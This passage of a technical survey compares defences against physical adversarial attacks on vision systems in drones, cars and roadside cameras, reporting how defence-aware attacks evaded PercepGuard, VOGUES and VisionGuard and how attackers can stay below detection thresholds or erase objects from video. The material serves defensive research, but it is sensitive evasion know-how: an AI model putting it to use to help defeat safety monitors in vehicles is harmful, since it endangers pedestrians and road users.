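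To test PercepGuard and VOGUES, the team inserted the pattern by computer into six recorded videos and ran four different trackers on them. The attacker knew each tracker in full. The average alarm rates were:

| Attack detector | Clean video | Ordinary umbrella | Pipeline-aware attack | Defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

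### PercepGuard and a label that never changes

This kind of tracker doesn't assign classes, so PercepGuard had no label to compare with the class it inferred. Xie and colleagues treated the label as always "pedestrian". They gave PercepGuard's released network the last ten boxes and counted an alarm whenever it inferred any other class.

A false alarm rate of 0.7% on drone video is surprisingly low, given that the network was trained on driving videos and Man and colleagues assume a camera with a fixed position and direction. The rate is probably low because the drone keeps the person's box centred and the same size, so the box hardly moves and the network can identify a pedestrian from the box's upright shape alone.

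The box's shape probably explains the other two figures as well. The pipeline-aware attack shrank the box without trying to keep a person's proportions, and its alarm rate ranged from 41.2% to 78.0%, depending on the tracker. The rate was lowest for the tracker that the attack fooled least, so the box may hardly have changed in some of the cases without an alarm. The defence-aware attacker shrank the box but kept it person-shaped, and the alarm rate fell to 2.8%.

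Xie and colleagues point out that the 2.8% alarm rate under attack is below the 5% false alarm rate from PercepGuard's original tests. The 0.7% false alarm rate on clean versions of the same drone videos is a fairer comparison. The rate under attack was four times as high, but still far too low to be much use as a warning.

The attack was also no less successful when it evaded PercepGuard. The team scored each attack by the share of frames in which it succeeded, averaged over criteria for success that ranged from lenient to strict. The unconstrained attack scored about 54%, and the one that evaded PercepGuard scored 57%. In the drone attack the label is true, so the attacker does not have to produce both a false label and a track that matches it. Those two goals conflicted in Man and colleagues' attack, which weakened their patches.

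### VOGUES and the ordinary umbrella

VOGUES, which looks for body parts inside each tracked box, needed more adaptation because it was designed for trackers that follow many objects. The team compared the tracker's box with the object detector box that overlapped it most. Their version raised an alarm if the overlap (IoU) was below 0.5 or if the network that checks how the body parts move gave a score below 0.5. That network wasn't public, so the team trained its own on poses from human action videos. The rebuilt version's false alarm rate on clean video was 3.7%, close to the 2.98% that Muller and colleagues measured on pedestrian images, which suggests that the reconstruction is reasonable.

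The ordinary umbrella raised the alarm rate to 66.3%, presumably because it hid much of the body from the networks. That is higher than the 52.4% for the defence-aware attack, so the alarm can't distinguish an attack from an umbrella. Xie and colleagues argue that a useful defence would have to not raise alarms for ordinary umbrellas, since the trackers mostly keep working when someone opens one.

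Still, a 52.4% alarm rate is much weaker evasion than a 2.8% rate. The rate varied widely by tracker, from 32.4% to 77.9%, and at the high end the attack caused slightly more alarms than the ordinary umbrella did. Evading VOGUES also lowered the average attack score from about 54% to 48%. If these alarm rates are shares of frames, which the paper doesn't specify, VOGUES would probably raise at least one alarm during an approach lasting several seconds.

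The usefulness of that alarm depends on how the drone responds to it. Stopping its approach whenever an umbrella hides the target does little harm when the drone is filming a hiker, but if police are using it to follow a suspect, anyone with a plain umbrella could keep it at a distance.

### Forecasting the vehicle's own motion

VisionGuard doesn't examine the tracked object at all. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionGuard*, monitor the motion of the vehicle that carries the camera. (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) used the name *VisionGuard* for an unrelated defence, which compresses a picture and checks whether an image classifier's output changes.)

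The idea is that printed attacks work at some distances and angles and fail at others. As a car approaches a stop sign with a patch on it, the object detector finds the sign, loses it and finds it again, so the car brakes unevenly. VisionGuard looks for that unevenness in four steps:

1. **Measure.** A Kalman filter combines GPS and motion-sensor readings into an estimate of the car's position, heading and speed.
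2. **Forecast.** A time-series model called ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts the same quantities from their recent values. It makes two forecasts. One uses every fifth frame of a longer history to predict a single value, and the other uses the last five frames to predict the next five values.
3. **Warn.** If both forecasts miss by more than their thresholds, VisionGuard enters a warning state for a fixed number of steps, typically 50.
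4. **Add up.** During the warning it sums the errors of both forecasts. If the total exceeds a limit, it reports an attack. Otherwise it returns to normal.

In simplified form, with $S_t$ for the measured state, the forecast is

$$\hat S_t = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i S_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{q}\theta_i\,\varepsilon_{t-i}$$

where the $\varepsilon$ values are earlier forecast errors, and the constants $\mu$, $\phi_i$ and $\theta_i$ come from recorded drives. For a warning that starts at time $t_w$ and lasts $l$ steps, the total is

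$$A = \sum_{t=t_w}^{t_w+l}\Big(\lVert S_t-\hat S_t^{\text{long}}\rVert + \lVert S_t-\hat S_t^{\text{short}}\rVert\Big)$$

The simplest forecast of this type assumes that the speed will change by the same amount as in the last step. Suppose a car brakes at 3 metres per second per second and VisionGuard checks it ten times a second, so its speed falls by 0.3 metres per second at each step. The forecast is wrong by 0.3 when braking starts and correct after that, so the total stays at 0.3. If the sign keeps disappearing and the car switches its brakes on or off every five steps, each switch adds another 0.3, and the total reaches 3 after 50 steps.

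In Han and colleagues' simulated example, a genuine stop sign triggered a warning that soon expired, while an attacked sign triggered a warning at frame 35 and an alarm at frame 65. VisionGuard detected all nine attacks the team tried. On a closed campus road, it detected every attack in 30 runs, with a false alarm rate of 0% for signs on one side and 3.3% for signs on the other.

Other results in the same paper were weaker. When the team varied the thresholds, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.95, so some clean runs were scored as more suspicious than some attacked ones. Heavy rain, dense fog and a very bumpy road also caused false alarms. Bad weather, like an attack, can make an object detector lose a sign from time to time, and VisionGuard cannot distinguish the two causes.

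### A steady approach looks normal

Xie and colleagues ran VisionGuard's official code in a drone simulator. They fitted the forecasting model to one clean flight, then tested it on another clean flight and one attacked flight, each about 13 seconds long. VisionGuard did not detect the attack with any combination of thresholds, even those strict enough to cause an alarm on the clean flight.

The researchers explain that a tracker's output changes smoothly, unlike that of an object detector working frame by frame. If the box shrinks steadily, the drone flies forward steadily and its motion is easy to forecast. Slow drift evades tests based on the Kalman filter for the same reason.

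Han and colleagues had argued that such steadiness is practically impossible to achieve. They offered a proof that the chance of fooling the object detector in every frame falls exponentially with the number of frames. But the proof multiplies the per-frame probabilities as if they were independent, which they aren't. They also limited their claims to stationary attack objects and left out screens and projectors.

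The drone test is also limited, because three short flights are too few to establish a detection rate. Han and colleagues had used 100 recorded drives to fit their model. The simulated approach may also have been smoother than a real one. When the team tried a printed umbrella on three commercial drones, two light models rushed at it and crashed, one in six of its ten flights and the other in eight of ten. The third flew forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5. VisionGuard might have detected such sudden movements, but nobody ran it on those flights.

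### Defences outside their intended use

PercepGuard's designers built it to catch false labels, and here the label was always right, so the 2.8% is consistent with their results for misclassification. But it contradicts their argument that PercepGuard should also catch some hijacking because false boxes are hard to move consistently.

The test also used the version of PercepGuard without vehicle data, so it didn't consider the drone's own speed, which is relevant evidence. If the box stays the same size as the drone flies forward, the person appears to be moving away at the drone's speed. At 5 metres per second, the person would seem to be running. At 1.4 metres per second, the person would seem to be walking at an ordinary pace, and the drone could still close from 12 metres to 2 in about seven seconds. Vehicle data could therefore force the attacker to bring the drone in more slowly, but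 probably couldn't stop the attack.

The umbrella's real position may be a better clue. As the drone approaches, the printed details spread apart in the picture, while the tracked box stays the same size. A geometric check such as PhyScout, which compares fixed points across frames, could in principle use that difference. Xie and colleagues outline how an attacker might evade PhyScout and PhySense, but they did not test either one.

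The umbrellas evaded the defences only in recorded video or simulation. Those that the team flew real drones against lacked the changes meant to evade the defences. A printed umbrella with those changes might make the bounding boxes jump about, as Man and colleagues' patches did outdoors.

Xie and colleagues published their code, videos and trained networks. They estimate that repeating the PercepGuard test takes about four hours of computing and the VOGUES test about ten. The public release of *VisionGuard* (2024) contains saved data for only one of the nine attacks, because the simulator is no longer maintained and the test vehicle isn't available to others.

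Han and colleagues also tested PercepGuard on stop signs, which the original patch tests didn't cover. It detected all the attacks that changed the sign's class and none of those that hid the sign, as its design would suggest. But an attack counted as detected if PercepGuard flagged even one frame, and the paper doesn't give its false alarm rate.

As of December 2026, the designers of the three defences do not appear to have published a reply to the drone tests, and no other group seems to have repeated them.

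### Plausible movement in other systems

The same gap exists for cars on the road. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* describes a fixed pattern on a car that makes it seem to cut in while the object detector still labels it a car. In tests on 220 scenarios from nuScenes, the pattern caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases. The paper doesn't test any attack detector, but a check based only on whether a car moves like a car would probably miss the attack.

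In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, the tracker swaps two people's identities, but even the bounding boxes are genuine. The attacker moves at no more than about 3 metres per second, and both people move like pedestrians, so comparing each object's class with its movement is unlikely to reveal the swap.

*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) measured a similar weakness in systems where vehicles share what their sensors detect. The defence it tested, which compares several frames, stopped more than 98% of attacks that ignored consistency over time, but only 63% of those planned to stay consistent over three frames. This drop is substantial, but much smaller than PercepGuard's fall from 60.7% to 2.8%.

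In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras over long runs of frames. In physical tests, the object detector's average confidence fell from 84% to 39%. The attack also remained effective against a program that searches for patches and an object detector that combines several frames. Neither checks whether a track makes sense, so it is still unknown how well a consistency check would work against the attack.

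## Hand-built rules and learned checks compared

No published study appears to have tested a purely hand-written check and a purely learned one on the same video attacks. The closest test was the LiDAR attack with cardboard around a parked car, where a hand-written turning limit caught far more than PercepGuard did. That result is weak evidence about rules and learning in general, because the rule used the direction the car was facing, which PercepGuard doesn't receive.

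On video, researchers have compared learned and mixed systems with each other. The drone tests in *FlyTrap* covered three, and all three contain a model fitted to data. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* compared another set on nuScenes driving data, using large patches:

| Attack detector | Detection rate | Attacked objects given the correct class | False alarm rate |
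|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 86.3% | 73.1% | 23.6% |
| PhySense | 91.5% | 86.5% | 8.8% |
| Trajectory–appearance network | 93.5% | 92.1% | 4.1% |

The network in the last row comes from the team that ran the comparison. Unlike PercepGuard, it was trained on attacks made with the same patch method.

### Why the published rates can't be ranked

PercepGuard's false alarm rate was 5% in the original tests, 23.3% in the PhySense team's tests, 23.6% in the table above and 0.7% on drone video. Because one attack detector's rate can vary by a factor of more than 30 between tests, a difference of a few percentage points between a rule in one paper and a learned check in another is very weak evidence that either is better.

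Papers also report results in different units. An innovation test makes a decision for every measurement, while PercepGuard's results are per track and PhyScout's perfect score is per attack. A ten-second track at 30 frames per second contains 300 measurements, so if errors were independent, a check that is wrong on 0.1% of clean measurements would raise a false alarm on 26% of such tracks. That is worse than a check that is wrong on 5% of clean tracks, even though the reported error rate is lower.

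The meaning of "clean" can also vary between tests. On nuScenes, the trajectory–appearance network's false alarm rate on clean tracks was 4.1% in the tests with large patches and 5.5% in those with small ones, although clean tracks have no patch. The clean tracks may have come from scenes in which another object was under attack, which would be a different test from one on ordinary traffic.

GPS researchers have compared the two kinds more directly. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) tested traditional methods, learned methods and a combination of both on the same false drone positions, and the combination did best on most measures. However, the team gave the learned methods prediction errors from its own physical model instead of their usual inputs, so the test compares ways of interpreting those errors, not the learned methods as originally designed.

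### What each kind needs

A hand-built rule needs measurements of the equipment. A Kalman filter test needs the variance of the measurement noise, and PhyScout needs the camera's focal length and optical centre to calculate where a 3D point should appear in the image. Someone also has to set the thresholds. Xu and colleagues chose theirs from the errors in normal and attacked runs, so even hand-set limits can depend on recorded attacks.

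A learned check needs labelled tracks, about 5,000 of them for PercepGuard. The trajectory–appearance network also needs examples of attacks. Without the training step that uses them, its detection rate fell from 93.5% to 79.8% and its false alarm rate rose from 4.1% to 25%. This is a disadvantage because nobody can collect examples of attacks that don't exist yet, but the network still worked against two attack methods missing from its training.

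### Which attacks each one covers

| Check | Type | Misclassification | Creation | Removal | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation tests | Model-based | No | No | No | Sudden shifts |
| Mu's frame comparison | Model-based | Not tested | Not tested | When the patch appears | Not tested |
| PhyScout | Model-based | When the class changes | Yes, in simulation | When the box disappears | Not tested |
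| 3D-TC2 (LiDAR) | Mixed | Not tested | When the object appears | No | Not tested |
| PercepGuard | Learned | Yes | Sometimes | No | Rarely |
| Trajectory–appearance network | Learned | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| PhySense | Mixed | Yes | No | No | No |
| VOGUES | Mixed | Yes | No | Yes | Large shifts |
| VisionGuard | Mixed | If the vehicle moves unevenly | If the vehicle moves unevenly | If the vehicle moves unevenly | Missed in the drone test |

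*FlyTrap* contains a similar overview, but it leaves out misclassification for VOGUES, which Muller and colleagues did test.

PhyScout covers more attack goals than PercepGuard because its designers could write a separate rule for each kind of contradiction. The two would complement each other, since PercepGuard can catch a false label that never changes and PhyScout can catch a bounding box that vanishes. Nobody has published a test of them together.

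### Computing time

The computation a check needs depends more on whether it processes the image than on whether it is hand-built or learned. A hand-built innovation test takes a few multiplications per track, and PercepGuard's learned network is also tiny because its only input is box coordinates.

PhyScout contains no neural network, but its search for keypoints makes it slow, taking up to 75 milliseconds. It needs no graphics processor and used about 8% of a desktop processor's capacity while the simulated car was moving. Xu and colleagues aim to stay within 100 milliseconds, a limit they take from industry guidance, and criticise learned checks for needing several hundred. That criticism is out of date, since the trajectory–appearance network adds 15 to 19 milliseconds per frame and PhySense adds 28 to 43, although these times were measured on a workstation with two powerful graphics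 processors.

Another way to save time is to run the slow part only when needed. Mu's program first compares two outputs, then searches for the patch only if they differ enough.

### New places and cameras

A geometric rule like PhyScout's should need only the new camera's calibration to work in another country, though its thresholds may not carry over as easily. An extended version of PhyScout failed completely in fog.

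PercepGuard learned where cars and people appear in pictures from American roads, which is a much narrower kind of knowledge. The trajectory–appearance network coped better with a change of place, perhaps because it measures position and speed in metres instead of pixels. The team trained it on BDD videos with the object detector YOLOv8 and then changed the dataset, the object detector or both:

| Test data | YOLOv8: detection rate | YOLOv8: false alarm rate | Faster R-CNN: detection rate | Faster R-CNN: false alarm rate |
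|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | 93.6% | 3.9% | 84.2% | 8.9% |
| nuScenes | 91.8% | 4.8% | 82.6% | 9.8% |
| KITTI | 96.8% | 2.1% | 87.1% | 7.1% |

These figures are for medium patches. Moving to another dataset made little difference, and the results were better on KITTI than on BDD. Changing the object detector lowered the detection rate by nine or ten points and at least doubled the false alarm rate. A manufacturer that updates its object detector would therefore have to test the defence again, and probably retrain it.

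### Explaining an alarm

PhyScout can draw its evidence on the picture. For a false obstacle, it shows where the keypoints would be if the obstacle were at the claimed distance, and where they actually are. An engineer can then see that the box contains only a distant kerb.

PercepGuard can report that a track labelled "person" looks like a car's, but not which feature of the track led to that result. Mixed systems fall in between. VOGUES can point to a box that has no matching body parts, and PhySense can list the scores for size, texture, behaviour and relations.

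A high matching error doesn't identify its cause, which may be an attack, fog or a badly calibrated camera. Knowing that the error was high helps a person investigate afterwards, but a car has to respond within a fraction of a second.

### The slack inside a rule

A hand-built rule raises an alarm only when the innovations, the differences between measured and predicted values, exceed a threshold, so an attacker can avoid triggering it by keeping them below that threshold. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) traces this method to attacks on power grids.

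The amount of slack depends on how good the prediction is. Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues (2024), in *AVMON*, tried to shrink it by adding a learned correction to a Kalman filter. Their system protects a vehicle's own sensors, so its data are positions, speeds and angles, not video. It works in four steps:

1. An extended Kalman filter predicts the next sensor readings. The team fitted its equations of motion to recorded journeys and used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best settings, to choose the noise values.
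2. A neural network with three hidden layers predicts the error that the filter is about to make.
3. The program subtracts both from the actual reading.
4. A change-detection method, which gives more weight to recent errors, turns what remains into a score. The program raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

With $y_k$ for the reading, $\hat y_k$ for the filter's prediction and $e_k$ for the network's correction, the remaining error is

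$$r_k = y_k - \hat y_k - e_k$$

If a car turns sharply and the filter predicts a position 2 metres too far along the old course, a correction of 1.8 metres leaves an error of 0.2 metres, so the threshold can be much lower.

| Prediction method | Average error on a loop | Largest error on a loop | Average error on a straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 1.77 m | 8.92 m | 0.08 m |
| With tuned noise values | 1.06 m | 6.46 m | 0.04 m |
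| With the learned correction too | 0.16 m | 0.49 m | 0.03 m |

The correction makes most of its difference in bends, where the filter's straight-line approximations fit badly.

Abdo and colleagues compared AVMON with SAVIOR, the rule-based system that adds up prediction errors. When they shifted a ground vehicle's GPS position, AVMON detected shifts of less than a metre, while SAVIOR detected only those above five metres. On a drone, AVMON detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 1%. SAVIOR would have needed a rate above 30% to detect as many. SAVIOR's designers had measured a rate below 2%, but on different flights and attacks, so the set-up matters a great deal here too. AVMON also raised alarms 0.6 seconds sooner on average, and about half of that lead remained without the change-detection step.

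They also tested PID-Piper, which uses a recurrent network to predict what the vehicle's controller will do. On winding drone routes, 97.7% of AVMON's predictions fell within a preset limit, compared with 85.0% of PID-Piper's. On gentler routes, the figures were 99.0% for AVMON and 96.4% for PID-Piper. In a separate set of tests, SAVIOR's figures on winding routes ranged from 89% to 95%. This might suggest that SAVIOR's rule predicts better than the purely learned PID-Piper, but the difference could also come from the tests. These figures measure how well the systems predict, not how well they detect attacks.

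The correction takes little computing time. AVMON took 12 milliseconds per step on a drone with a small Raspberry Pi computer, compared with 7.5 without the network.

An attacker who stayed just below the threshold could do less damage against AVMON than against SAVIOR in the same time. Abdo and colleagues acknowledge that this only delays the attacker, though the delay may give a proximity sensor time to detect the error. The network may also create a new weakness, because its inputs include the sensor readings that the attacker falsifies. An attacker might be able to push the correction in a direction that hides the attack, a possibility Abdo and colleagues didn't test.

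AVMON's gains probably wouldn't be as large for other objects in a video, whose steering commands the vehicle doesn't know.

### Other mixtures

AVMON starts with physics and adds learning, while other systems, such as 3D-TC2, apply a hand-written rule to a network's prediction. The 2024 review *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a system for connected cars that feeds a neural network's output to a Kalman filter with a chi-squared test. VOGUES, PhySense and VisionGuard also combine fitted models with hand-written rules or thresholds.

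Combining hand-built rules with learned checks doesn't automatically remove the slack an attacker can exploit. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents an attack that falsifies a car's internal sensor data and makes the car leave its lane while keeping the score of an innovation test at its normal level. At a false alarm rate of 1%, two learned detectors that examined only the falsified signal caught 0.1% of the attack samples. Others that compared several signals caught about 25%, because the car's real drift showed up in signals the attacker hadn't changed. Two of these had trained on labelled examples of the same attack. Access to other signals improved detection, and a hand-built rule could use those signals too.

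### Gradients and unfamiliar behaviour

An attacker who has a neural network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the alarm score and adjust the patch accordingly. When attackers did this to the trajectory–appearance network, its detection rate fell from 93.5% to 76.1%.

Simple rules offer no protection from this kind of calculation. An attacker needs only a line of algebra to find the largest error a CUSUM test will miss. PhyScout is harder to attack this way because some of its steps, such as choosing the best match for a keypoint, have no gradient. Xu and colleagues replaced these steps with approximations and optimised patches for 2,000 rounds, but the matching error stayed below half the limit of 10. (For the largest patch, they report an average error of 4.69 and a maximum of 4.51, which can't both be right.) Steps without gradients slow an attacker down, but a better approximation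 might still succeed.

Learned checks also make mistakes when genuine behaviour is rare in the training data. Hard braking briefly pushed the trajectory–appearance network's score to its alarm threshold. A Kalman filter that assumes constant velocity also has trouble with hard braking, but an engineer can work out how hard a car can brake and allow for it. The usual remedy for a network is to add training examples, but nobody can list every unusual event in advance.

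The network is least reliable for pedestrians and cyclists, the road users most at risk. Its scores clearly separated attacked buses and trucks from clean ones, but the scores for attacked and clean objects overlapped more for pedestrians and bicycles, whose movements are naturally less regular.

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give an overturned truck as an example of a familiar object in an unfamiliar state. If the object detector still labels it a truck, a learned check might flag the correct label because the bounding box has an unusual shape for a truck. They argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they find wrong outputs, since unusual inputs aren't always dangerous.

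### What false alarms cost

Suppose that a car's software follows 1,000 tracks an hour and the attack detector has a false alarm rate of 5%. That makes 50 false alarms an hour, or almost one a minute. Suppose also that one track in 100,000 is under attack and the attack detector catches 99% of attacks. These traffic figures are invented, but real attacks are presumably rare. The share of alarms that are real is

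$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.05 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0002$$

or about one in 5,000. In 100 hours of driving, the car would follow 100,000 tracks and raise about 5,000 false alarms and one real one.

Catching every attack instead of 99% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would make about one alarm in 500 real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, an engineer would have to test about 300,000 clean tracks and get no false alarms. The tests of PercepGuard, VOGUES and PhySense are all far too small to show this.

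Raising an alarm only when two checks agree reduces false alarms, but the pair misses any attack that either check misses. If each check had a false alarm rate of 5% and their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only 0.25% of clean tracks, or 2.5 an hour at 1,000 clean tracks an hour. The real reduction would be smaller because both checks probably use boxes from the same object detector, and fog or a missed frame can mislead them together.

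The same figures limit how drastic the response to an alarm can be. If one alarm in 5,000 is real, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a real attack is more than 5,000 times the harm a needless response causes. Slowing down slightly may meet this condition, but emergency braking on a motorway almost certainly doesn't, because a needless stop can cause a crash.

### What a vehicle should do on an alarm

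Ferreira and colleagues observe that most research on safety monitors deals with finding errors, although a monitor also has to trigger a suitable reaction. Work on consistency checks also focuses mostly on detection. Abdo and colleagues leave the reaction out of their design but discuss several options. One is to replace the suspicious readings with predicted ones, as PID-Piper does, but they consider this potentially dangerous. The vehicle could instead ignore only the affected sensors, if it has others that measure the same thing. Otherwise, it could switch to a safe mode or alert a person.

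PhyScout proposes that, after an alarm, the car ignore the action that the attack would cause. For a false obstacle, this means not braking, and if the alarm is wrong, the car hits a real object. This response doesn't help when an attack hides a pedestrian, because the danger is that the car takes no action.

PhySense and the trajectory–appearance network replace an object's label, which works only if the correct class is among the system's classes. A dog crossing the road fits none of the five classes that many of these tests use. Ferreira and colleagues advise that the reaction to an unknown kind of object shouldn't depend on finding a better label for it.

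A safer approach is to choose an action that is acceptable whichever output is right. If the object detector's label is "person" and the track looks like a car's, both outputs still indicate that something is there. Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar problem for an emergency braking system that should stop for pedestrians but only slow down a little for moving vehicles. A simple laser sensor can't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, and stopping for everything would make the car almost unusable. When the label and track disagree about whether the object is a car or a person, the vehicle could leave more room, slow down gently and check the object's distance with another sensor. It should brake hard only if a collision is close, when the label hardly matters.

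An alarm can also start a slower, more thorough check. Even at 50 alarms an hour, a check that takes a tenth of a second would add only five seconds of computing per hour. This makes a high false alarm rate much easier to tolerate, provided that the second check uses different evidence. The vehicle should respond only mildly until the second check finishes, since an attacker may be trying to trigger the alarm.

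### Who detects removed objects

Consistency checks are worst at detecting removal attacks, which are perhaps the most dangerous kind because a car doesn't brake for a pedestrian it hasn't detected. PhyScout, VOGUES and Mu's program can each detect some removal attacks, but they need either the object to still be visible in the picture or footage of the scene from before the attack began.

*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has broken into the computer attached to a fixed roadside camera and erases objects from the video. The attack program finds each pedestrian or vehicle, copies over it the same part of the picture from the most recent frame in which that part was empty, and blends the edges. In tests at an intersection in South Carolina, the attack succeeded in 94.48% of frames and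 reduced the number of detected objects by up to 97.59%. Several existing programs for detecting edited images had trouble distinguishing the altered frames from real ones.

Hasan and colleagues didn't test any consistency checks, but most would probably fail. VOGUES would find no body parts, because the edited picture contains none. PhyScout's removal rule needs keypoints on the missing object to keep matching, and these would be gone too. AdvIT would rebuild the current frame from earlier ones that the attacker had also edited. The detector might briefly pick up the pedestrian in the few frames where the attack failed, but a tracker that needs several matches to confirm an object would discard these detections as noise.

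The attack takes 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame, while a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 0.033 seconds. The attacker would have to delay or drop frames, and a timing check could detect this until faster hardware lets the attack keep up with the camera. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from a sensor outside the attacker's control. A LiDAR or radar unit could detect an object where the video shows an empty road, but this works only if the car slows down for objects that no camera has identified.
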